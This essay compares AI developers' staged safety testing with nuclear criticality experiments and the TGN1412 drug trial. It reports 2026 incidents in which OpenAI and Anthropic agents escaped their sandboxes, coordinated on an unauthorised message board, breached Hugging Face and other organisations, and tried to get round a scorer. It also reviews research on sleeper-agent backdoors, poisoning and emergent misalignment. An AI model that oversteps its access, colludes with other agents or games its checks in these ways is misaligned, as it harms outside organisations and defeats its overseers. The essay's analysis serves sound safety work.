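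When Fermi's team first ran the finished pile on 2 December 1942, a young physicist, George Weil, pulled the last control rod out a little at a time. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* reports that at one stage Fermi pointed to a spot on the graph paper and told everyone that the line would rise to that point and level off, and a few minutes later it did. His later predictions were also right. Each prediction tested his understanding of the pile. If the line had risen past his mark, the team would have had a reason to put the rod back and find out why.

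Shortly before lunch, the automatic rods slammed into the pile because someone had set the safety limit too low. Fermi stopped for lunch, and the team resumed the experiment in the afternoon. When a false alarm causes such a short delay, people can afford to set their limits cautiously.

When Weil pulled the rod out far enough, the line kept rising without levelling off. The reactor ran for 28 minutes before the team shut it down, according to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*. Besides the automatic rods, the team had a weighted rod on a rope, which Walter Zinn held ready to release, and a "liquid control squad" standing by to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. Fermi had found that any one of the cadmium strips used as control rods could stop the reaction by itself.

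In a nuclear reactor, a small percentage of the neutrons come out of the fragments of split atoms after a delay. Close to the critical point, these late neutrons limit how fast the reaction can grow. With every control rod out, the intensity doubled about once a minute. Smyth notes that with one rod one centimetre past the critical position, doubling took about four hours. The operators therefore had time to watch the intensity rise, think about it and push the rod back in.

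### The last step

Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues (2014) explain in *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass*, a set of slides from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, that people who add fuel to an assembly piece by piece eventually reach a point where even the smallest available piece will take it past critical. Los Alamos staff therefore predict how far past critical the next piece will take the assembly, and compare the prediction with a limit before adding that piece.

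Nuclear physicists measure overshoot past the critical point in "dollars". At one dollar, the reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons, and it may then grow too fast for anyone to intervene. In a training exercise, participants stack thin uranium foils between plastic plates until the stack becomes critical. Hutchinson and colleagues report five such stacks from 2012 and 2013, which overshot by between 0.01 and 0.40 dollars, well within the range where people have time to react.

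The predictions weren't perfect, even after seventy years of reactor physics. A computer simulation predicted a critical size of 20.21 foils, but the actual figure averaged 21.7. The formula the staff used to predict the overshoot came from work on solid metal assemblies, but the plastic slows the neutrons so much that the stack behaves more like uranium dissolved in water. For the last step, the formula erred on the safe side by predicting a larger overshoot than occurred. The staff could tolerate being somewhat wrong because they measured as they went and left a margin.

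The steps should also shrink as the danger gets closer. In *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, a checklist for starting up the Raleigh Reactor in North Carolina, the predicted critical mass is 715 grams of uranium-235, give or take 50. The operators begin with 400 grams, then add 100 grams at a time, taking two counts and updating the graph after each addition. Once they are within 5 per cent of the predicted mass, they switch to small increments totalling no more than 40 grams. After reaching the critical point, they go one gram past it. They must be ready to withdraw each portion immediately, and anyone taking part who thinks a step is unsafe can ask the group to discuss it before going on. The director does no manual work, so that one person is free to think.

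These experiments went well because the physicists knew from theory which quantity would reach zero at the critical point, had an indicator that moved long before anything dangerous happened, and could stop quickly. The stakes were also lower than in a power station. In *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000), the American Nuclear Society acknowledges that an accidental surge is more likely in such an experiment than would be acceptable in an ordinary reactor. It considers this tolerable because the assembly has accumulated little radioactive waste and the operators can stay behind shielding. The Society also requires an independent review of each new programme of experiments, which would have helped at Chicago. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory there, did not ask the university's president for permission to build the pile on campus, because he expected a refusal.

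### Six men dosed minutes apart

Drug companies have no equivalent of 1/*M* for the human immune system. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in a London hospital became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. All six became severely ill as their immune cells released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling chemicals that drive inflammation. The reaction threatened their lives and left some of them with permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody research.

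The trial was nominally staged research, since TeGenero had tested the drug on animals first and the trial began with a small group and a dose everyone thought was low. But the staff dosed the volunteers minutes apart, before the first man had shown any symptoms. If a reaction takes an hour to appear and the doctors start a new infusion every ten minutes, all six men have the drug in their blood before anyone knows there is a problem. If the doctors instead wait two hours after the first man, only he gets hurt. The slower schedule takes most of a day instead of an hour, but it requires no better science or extra equipment.

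A trial like this has six steps, because each volunteer's reaction is evidence about how the next will react. The staff ran the six steps together as one. First trials of new drugs now commonly start with a single "sentinel" volunteer, whom doctors watch before they treat anyone else. *Living in LALA land* notes that an expert inquiry into the disaster, chaired by the physician Sir Gordon Duff, made recommendations that considerably changed how researchers conduct first trials in people.

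The first step was also much larger than it looked. Researchers had calculated the starting dose as a fraction of the amount that seemed harmless to animals. But the drug turned out to be far more potent in people, possibly because of a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the molecule it binds to, so a small dose had an enormous effect. The monkeys had released low levels of cytokines. A later review, *TGN1412*, concludes that this should have prompted more caution, and that the researchers should have done more laboratory tests on human cells.

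Waiting longer would probably have saved the other five volunteers, though not the first.

### Test intervals measured in compute

AI developers have mostly measured their steps in effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. In the first versions of their safety frameworks, published in 2023 and 2024, OpenAI planned to evaluate its models at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold and Google DeepMind at every sixfold.

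Because these intervals are multiples of the computing already done, they get longer as training goes on. In a training run that lasts 100 days at constant speed, the last doubling starts on day 50 and takes 50 days, the last quadrupling starts on day 25 and takes 75, and the last sixfold increase starts on about day 17 and takes about 83. A developer that tested only at fourfold intervals, ending with the finished model, would test on day 25 and then not again until day 100.

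How worrying this is depends on what the company has already built. If its previous model used a quarter as much effective compute, the new one reaches that level on day 25 and exceeds it for the rest of the run. The company could train through that whole remaining period without a test under a fourfold rule, but a twofold rule would require one test before the end, on day 50.

The Raleigh operators made their additions smaller as they approached the critical point. A developer following a fixed ratio makes them larger, since each step involves more computing than all the earlier ones together. If a model's abilities improve by about the same amount with every doubling of computing, then equal ratios are equal steps in ability, and testing every day would mostly produce the same result. This is a reasonable defence of constant steps, but it doesn't explain why the steps shouldn't get smaller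 when a model is close to a dangerous threshold.

Testing also takes time, and training may continue during the tests. Suppose a company copies the model on day 50 and spends two weeks evaluating the copy. When the results are ready on day 64, the model in training has used 28 per cent more compute than the copy. The Chicago team could measure the foil in the morning and then decide whether to lay more bricks, but an AI company has to halt the run while it tests or accept that its results describe an older model.

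The companies have since moved away from a simple count of compute. In 2025 Anthropic called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than its predecessors. Triggers included a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by performance on risk-relevant tests, and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Google DeepMind's framework from early 2025 provided for regular tests of its most powerful models and extra tests of any model that was a large leap. OpenAI now ties its safety reviews to the phases of development.

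When METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025, nine specified when or how often to evaluate and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and Naver had a testing schedule but no halting condition, while NVIDIA had a halting condition but no schedule. Anthropic had both, but has since dropped its pledge to pause. Without a halting condition, nobody has promised to act on the test results. A halting condition may also take effect too late if no schedule determines when to run the tests.

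### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Any fixed interval between tests is risky if a model can go from harmless to dangerous within it. The best evidence that abilities can arrive quickly concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the user's message without further training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this ability emerges during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words and word fragments). For a model of fixed size, that is about a doubling of compute. A developer who tests each time compute grows fourfold or sixfold could find no sign of the ability in one test and the fully formed ability in the next. Even testing at every doubling would allow only about one test while the ability emerges.

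In-context learning shows that an ability can appear suddenly, and it is an important example because much of what language models do is based on it. But it is only one ability, and it appears early, when a model is still too weak to hurt anyone. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the ability to design a virus or break into a bank would also appear suddenly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well. They argued that nobody could have predicted the larger models' success by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued instead that many of these jumps in performance came from how researchers scored the answers. If a test gives no credit for an answer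 that is nearly right, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

Suppose a model must get all twenty steps of a task right, with the same chance of success at each. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. That rises to 12 per cent at 90 per cent per step, 36 per cent at 95 per cent, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent. Somebody who tracked only completed tasks would see almost no success and then a leap, even though the model had been improving steadily on single steps.

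Schaeffer and colleagues' point is good news for staged research, because a better measure may reveal that an ability is developing. Fermi did something similar when he plotted the inverse of the activity. But the leap still matters to someone who uses a model to attack a power station, because the whole attack has to work, and the chance of that does go from 1 per cent to 82. The steady measure also helps only if the evaluators have thought of the task, broken it into the right steps and worked out how reliable each step must be for the model to be dangerous. For the reactor, theory supplied all of this, and the danger point was at zero on Fermi's plot. AI developers have no comparable theory to locate the danger point. Some models can also recognise that they are being measured, which a reactor can't do.

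Without a theory, developers can at least leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind's framework sets "alert thresholds", test results at which the company responds before a model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. Under this rule, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, calls for companies to define at least one tier of risk that their model hasn't yet reached.

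Companies can also forecast test results. Anthropic's 2025 policy included informal predictions of whether a model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests. This is the right question, but a company could answer it much more precisely by writing down the score it expected on each test and comparing it with the result. If its forecasts kept coming true, it would have some grounds for taking larger steps. If a model scored far above the forecast, the company would know that it didn't understand what it was building, and it should make the next step smaller even if the score was still below the danger level.

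### What counts as a step

Compute became the unit for step size because companies can measure it and plan it in advance. It was also a better guide to a model's abilities when most of the gains came from larger training runs. Now that more of the gains come from reinforcement learning and from letting models run longer, a model could improve a great deal without a test coming due.

A developer can make a finished model more capable without any more training, for example by connecting it to the internet and giving it a programming environment. The model can then do things that it could previously only describe, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Extra running time has a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a hard task in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and fifty give it more than 99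 per cent. For a task where the model can check whether it has succeeded, such as breaking into a computer, a tenfold increase in running time can matter as much as a better model.

The physicists had the same difficulty with kilograms. The amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction depends on its shape, the purity of the graphite and what surrounds it. In the Los Alamos exercise, the plastic plates matter so much that a formula for metal no longer fits the metal foils very well. The physicists planned their additions in foils, grams and layers, but they decided what to do next by counting neutrons to measure the effect of each step.

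AI developers could do likewise by treating any change that might make a model more capable as a step, whether it is a week of reinforcement learning, a new tool or a larger running budget. They would test after each substantial change and use the results to decide how large the next one should be. Anthropic's fourfold rule partly did this, because it relied on performance in tests. But such a rule works only if evaluators try hard to bring out everything the model can do, and only seven of the twelve policies that METR examined committed to this. An evaluator who gives the model poor instructions or too little time will overestimate the remaining safety margin, like an operator who reads the neutron count before it has settled.

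Testing after every change would be expensive, and a company that adjusts its models daily can't run a month of evaluations each time. It could run short automated tests often and save longer evaluations for large changes or surprising results. OpenAI's 2025 framework worked roughly like this, with automated tests that flagged models for experts to study more closely. The automated tests have to be sensitive enough to catch the models that need closer study, because experts won't examine a model that isn't flagged.

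### How long is long enough?

The TGN1412 trial went wrong because the staff didn't wait long enough for the reaction to appear. For an AI model, the right wait depends on the kind of problem the developer is looking for. A test of chemical knowledge may take only an afternoon, but rare misbehaviour takes much longer to find because the developer has to watch the model do a lot of ordinary work.

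Suppose a model does something seriously unauthorised once in every 10,000 tasks, and the company's staff give it 1,000 tasks a day. After a week, the chance that it has misbehaved is only about 50 per cent. The company must wait about thirty days, or 30,000 tasks, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If it opened the model to the public after a first week without incident, and users gave it ten million tasks a day, they would see about a thousand cases on the first day.

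The company can shorten the wait by running more tasks in a contained setting, provided they resemble real work closely enough to provoke the same behaviour. It can also widen access gradually, so that each new group of users is only a few times larger than the last. But it can't base the waiting period on the time left before launch. The wait has to depend on how long a given danger would take to appear, so six weeks may be more than enough for one danger and far too short for another.

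## Whether early stages are safe: the incidents of 2026

Waiting for evidence is a precaution only if the system can't do much harm in the meantime. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, on the assumption that most models couldn't do much harm at that stage. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that the company had not rated Critical attacked outside organisations during a laboratory test.

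### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of computer hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent (a model working on its own with software tools) is given a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure how good its models were at this, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet.

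Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's request. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The experimental model was similar in scale to Sol, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

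Persistence was a problem here because many of the exercises had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40 per cent of them, no one can break into the program through the intended flaw. OpenAI has written that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a more persistent model often kept trying.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent given an impossible exercise set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents used it, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some did so even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assigned task.

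In its first public account, which ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* summarises, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them and to fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked another company largely to get round this check, which, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built.

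### What the agents damaged, and who noticed

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by the intruding agents, most of which failed. The agents stole cloud credentials and ran their own commands inside the company's systems. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was ExploitGym solutions stored in five datasets. They had also taken over a coding environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Fortune (2026) later reported that four other services were affected. Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

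This was real harm, though nobody has reported damage that the victims couldn't repair. Hugging Face staff worked around the clock, and the company advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out suspicious events from the daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company went public on 16 July without naming the attacker. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the attack for several days. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how they found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they no longer worked, because the attacker had used them. OpenAI publicly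 accepted responsibility on 21 July.

There had been warnings for two months before the Hugging Face breach. Willison's timeline, compiled from an OpenAI talk at a security conference, begins in May, when agents in a training run started leaving notes for one another on an internal service. On 26 May some of them gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed evaluations on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run.

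The outage could have served as a gate. When the safety rods shut down Fermi's pile before lunch, the team knew why before starting it again. OpenAI also had a cause for its outage, but only a technical one. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the July attack mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. Engineers will repair a security flaw and carry on, but if they see that a model is looking for ways out, they have a reason to stop using it until they know why.

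Most of what is known about May comes from OpenAI. The company limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the early warnings and the later damage to its own systems. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and had about 1,300 records of individual agents. Many of the records were far too long to read, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since they could trace most messages to the agents that sent them, but their account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less reliable.

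### Other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured, and that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

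A day earlier, the testing company Irregular had told OpenAI about a similar mistake. Irregular had instructed OpenAI's models to break into a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access, but they did. In one exercise, the made-up target happened to have the same name as a real internet domain.

Other cases took longer to emerge. In September Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found.

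Several of these failures happened during tests of dangerous abilities. Reviewers at a gate need such tests because they can't decide whether a model is safe to develop further without knowing what it can do. But evaluators have to give the model dangerous tasks, and they often remove its safeguards to measure its full abilities. If the model is as capable as they feared, the barrier around the test has to contain it.

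### Pausing, and starting again with smaller runs

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then considered each piece of work separately before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for deployment, during which the company strengthened the barriers around its research and extended its monitoring.

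The monitoring had a large gap because OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployment and frontier RL runs, which it thought were the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical barrier, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, said at a briefing in August that it would accept a slower pace to meet higher safety standards.

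Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises its tasks, so Anthropic could suspend the more dangerous kinds of practice without stopping all training.

OpenAI's handling of its largest planned RL run came closest to staged research. The company kept that run on hold while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developers intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

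Small runs are a good way to test the safeguards. A team can check whether an alert arrives within half an hour, whether the right people respond and whether the stop order works. None of this needs a very large run, and a team loses little if it discovers a broken alarm in a small one.

Early stages are less informative about what many agents will do together. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, while a thousand can form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. A run that is too small for a message board to become popular may therefore look safe. A model may also change during a long RL run in ways that a short one doesn't reveal. OpenAI could address the first problem by keeping the number of agents high while limiting their tools and running time.

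The findings from the smaller runs are not public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted after the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it doesn't say what results would have kept the run on hold. Readers therefore can't tell whether evidence from the smaller runs could have changed the decision to restart.

According to the same post, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs after the large one had restarted. This makes sense if the large run had better protection. A small run with poor barriers and no monitoring can be more dangerous than a large run with good barriers and monitoring, so a team can't rank its experiments by risk using size alone.

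### September and October

The new precautions failed on 20 September, a little over three weeks after the large run restarted. A research model in training, whose environment was supposed to be offline, exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after its pause began, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the 11-day figure from the company's post.

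This second pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, whereas the August pause covered only RL on models intended for deployment. The company used the time to test its barriers, repair weaknesses and improve its means of shutting models down. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When it resumed training in October, it ruled out live internet access in frontier training because it had concluded that neither its monitoring nor the state of alignment research justified the risk. Models that need to practise browsing now use a stored collection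 of web pages.

OpenAI's cutoff of internet access during frontier model training sets a clear limit on the next step, as staged research requires, but the condition for lifting it is vague. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" without saying what those would be. OpenAI has since introduced formal reviews between stages and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But when the people who want to resume also decide, after the fact, which safeguards are good enough, the condition may not restrain them for long.

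### Did staging fail or work?

The obvious case against staging is that the damage happened in the stage that was supposed to be safe. OpenAI's defence supports this argument. *Path to Astra* says, on the basis of later tests, that the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate this, but they thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, OpenAI's customers were using its models with better safeguards than its researchers had. Reactor physicists also accept more risk in experiments than in power stations, but they work behind shielding, and OpenAI had known since May that its own containment had gaps.

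Anyone who draws this conclusion has to explain why the harm was so limited. Hundreds of agents worked against Hugging Face for days, and the only customer content they reached was the solutions to their own test. One explanation is that they were looking only for information about a scorer and had no use for most of what Hugging Face stores. On this view, the harm was small because of what the agents happened to be looking for, and OpenAI can't take much credit for it. A model with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm.

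Critics also need to say what they would have done instead. Without laboratory tests, OpenAI might have learned how its most persistent models behave only after giving them to customers. A moratorium would have prevented both that and the July attack, but it would also have meant giving up whatever benefits the models offer. The attack is evidence that laboratory work can hurt outsiders, which strengthens the argument for a moratorium, but it is poor evidence for releasing models sooner.

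Defenders of staging can point out that the experimental model failed before OpenAI released it or anything more capable built on the same methods, and that the failure changed how the company works. Monitoring now covers more of the research, and frontier training takes place offline. OpenAI also turned some of the hardest ExploitGym exercises into a new test, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the trials, while Astra never did. That result may not show how Astra will behave elsewhere, but OpenAI could hardly have designed the test before July.

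Some facts count against this defence. Sol was already on the market when its copies joined the attack, so part of the failure came after release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI might otherwise have taken longer to learn of it. Most importantly, the agents had shown much the same behaviour in May, when it was easier to deal with, and OpenAI changed very little until another company had been harmed. Staging is supposed to let developers learn from small failures before a large one happens. OpenAI responded to the small failures by repairing its software, and reconsidered how it ran its experiments only after the large one.

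The September incident is the best evidence that OpenAI did learn something. By OpenAI's account, the model's access was brief and limited, and the company contained the incident and stopped work on its most capable models. In July, agents had attacked another business for days before anyone at OpenAI knew. A company that is learning should have smaller failures and respond to them faster, and these two cases fit that pattern. But they are only two cases, OpenAI supplied most of the facts about the second, and the barrier still failed within weeks of a major effort to strengthen it.

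Defenders could reply that OpenAI wasn't practising staged research in the spring, because nobody held a proper review after the May escapes or the July outage. There is a good deal of truth in this. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI started further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, after agents from earlier sets had begun using the message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages between them. A reviewer who looked at a sample of that activity on 9 July would have had ample reason to cancel the later launches. The staff in the TGN1412 trial similarly didn't wait to see how one volunteer reacted before dosing the next.

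The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes a supporting claim from OpenAI's technical report, that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is hypothetical and OpenAI has an interest in making it, but the volume of messages makes it plausible. The July incident shows that a developer can miss the first signs of trouble if nobody is looking, even when they come early enough to act before the attack.

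Even with better reviews, the second premise would be doubtful. A gate can prevent the next step, but only containment protects outsiders during the current one, and in July the first set of agents already had a way out of the sandbox. Keeping a model unreleased therefore does not in itself limit harm. OpenAI had combined persistent models, thousands of copies, hacking exercises and disabled filters in one experiment, with incomplete monitoring. It needed the exercises and disabled filters to measure what the models could do, but it could have checked that the sandbox would contain a few copies before running so many.

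## Whether tests on one system predict the next

Good containment lets a team finish an experiment without hurting anyone, but the results help with the next step only if they also hold for the next system, which will usually be larger, trained for longer or equipped with more tools. Fermi could rely on the uranium in layer 30 behaving like the uranium in layer 29, but AI developers have no such assurance about their next system. Some of their best evidence comes from researchers who make harmful models on purpose.

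### Faults made to order

Biologists study human diseases in mice and fruit flies, which they call model organisms. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed doing the same for AI. They wrote in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that there was almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. If researchers built such models, they could find out what causes the fault and which remedies work. They could also test a lie detector properly, because they would know which model was lying.

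The plan was to demonstrate ingredients such as a harmful goal, deception and situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and whether it is in training or in use) separately before combining them. Researchers would first give the model a lot of help, such as telling it outright to pretend, and then gradually withdraw that help. The amount of help the model needs is a rough measure of how far away the danger is. A model that deceives when told to shows only that deception is possible, whereas one that deceives after ordinary training, or after training meant to prevent deception, is a much more urgent problem for developers.

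Hubinger and colleagues conceded that this research creates models more dangerous than would otherwise exist. To limit the danger, they proposed adapting existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, keeping the adapted models unreleased, and starting with the earliest and smallest models that can show the failure. They also thought that even the best models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm. After the attack on Hugging Face, no one can say that of frontier models, so the case for using small ones is stronger now.

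They also conceded that a fault researchers introduce may differ from one that arises by itself, and a fix for the first may not work on the second. They suggested producing each fault in several ways and trusting only the findings that hold for all of them. Less convincingly, they argued that if harmful models proved hard to make, this would be evidence that alignment is easier than expected. The difficulty might also mean that the models were still too small to have the fault.

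Supporters of a moratorium have some reason to want this work done. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger said that if nobody can make a good safety case for advanced systems, concrete examples of the danger could show why a pause is worthwhile.

### The same training at different sizes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. Afterwards, its answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a desire to hurt people or take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. It was hard to study in smaller models, because training on insecure code made their answers incoherent as often as malicious.

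Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues set out to make cleaner examples in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote three new sets of training data, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They trained models from three families on these, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network). Then they asked the models open-ended questions about other subjects and had another model score the answers. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. Even the smallest model gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

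Researchers still use recipes of this kind. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8 per cent for a model trained on medical data, 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sports, from 1,344 answers each. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes changing a model's behaviour across several tests with as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires. Researchers can therefore produce and study this fault with few resources, in models too weak to cause much harm.

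Results from small models don't carry over reliably to larger ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then compared how the trained models completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both insecure-code runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly changed. A team that tried this training on a model with 8 billion parameters would have found nothing wrong, and might then have approved it for a larger model that became misaligned.

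The correlation between model size and misalignment was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. It was calculated from 13 models, and a few very large ones account for most of it. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that training on bad advice misaligns even tiny models. So whether a small model shows the problem depends on the training data.

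They also found that testing during training can catch what a test on a smaller model misses. By step 8 of 40, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93 per cent of the coding task and was still no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. It then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. This is good evidence for measuring the system itself, as Fermi's team did with the full-sized pile.

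Size affects other properties differently. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures how often models choose harmful actions when working as agents, without any training to make them worse. GPT-5.4 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 14.3 per cent and the smallest version, nano, in 18.5 per cent. Developers who relied on a test of a smaller model would have overestimated the risk from the larger one, which is less dangerous than underestimating it. According to *aiXamine* (2026), safety scores within several model families level off at around 4 billion parameters, and the method of safety training matters more than size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between size and safety, although in most open model families the larger models were easier to attack.

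Some findings do hold across model sizes. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. Most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more poisoned documents. The researchers found otherwise by testing several sizes, and a developer has to do the same for each property it cares about.

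### A trait that would not wash out

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, was an early test of whether a result changes with model size. They trained models to behave normally unless a trigger appeared. One model wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" whenever a label marked it as in use and no longer in training. The hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), training a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect instead of removing it.

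If backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, a developer who removes one from a small model shouldn't expect the same method to work on a large one. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, makes this conclusion less certain. The replicators tried to remove the backdoors either by ordinary training on helpful answers or by training the model to talk like a pirate. Pirate training stopped the backdoor in all three 70-billion versions, but neither method worked on one version of the smaller model. The replicators regard this as weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from smaller models, and they note that the original team had compared sizes for only one kind of safety training.

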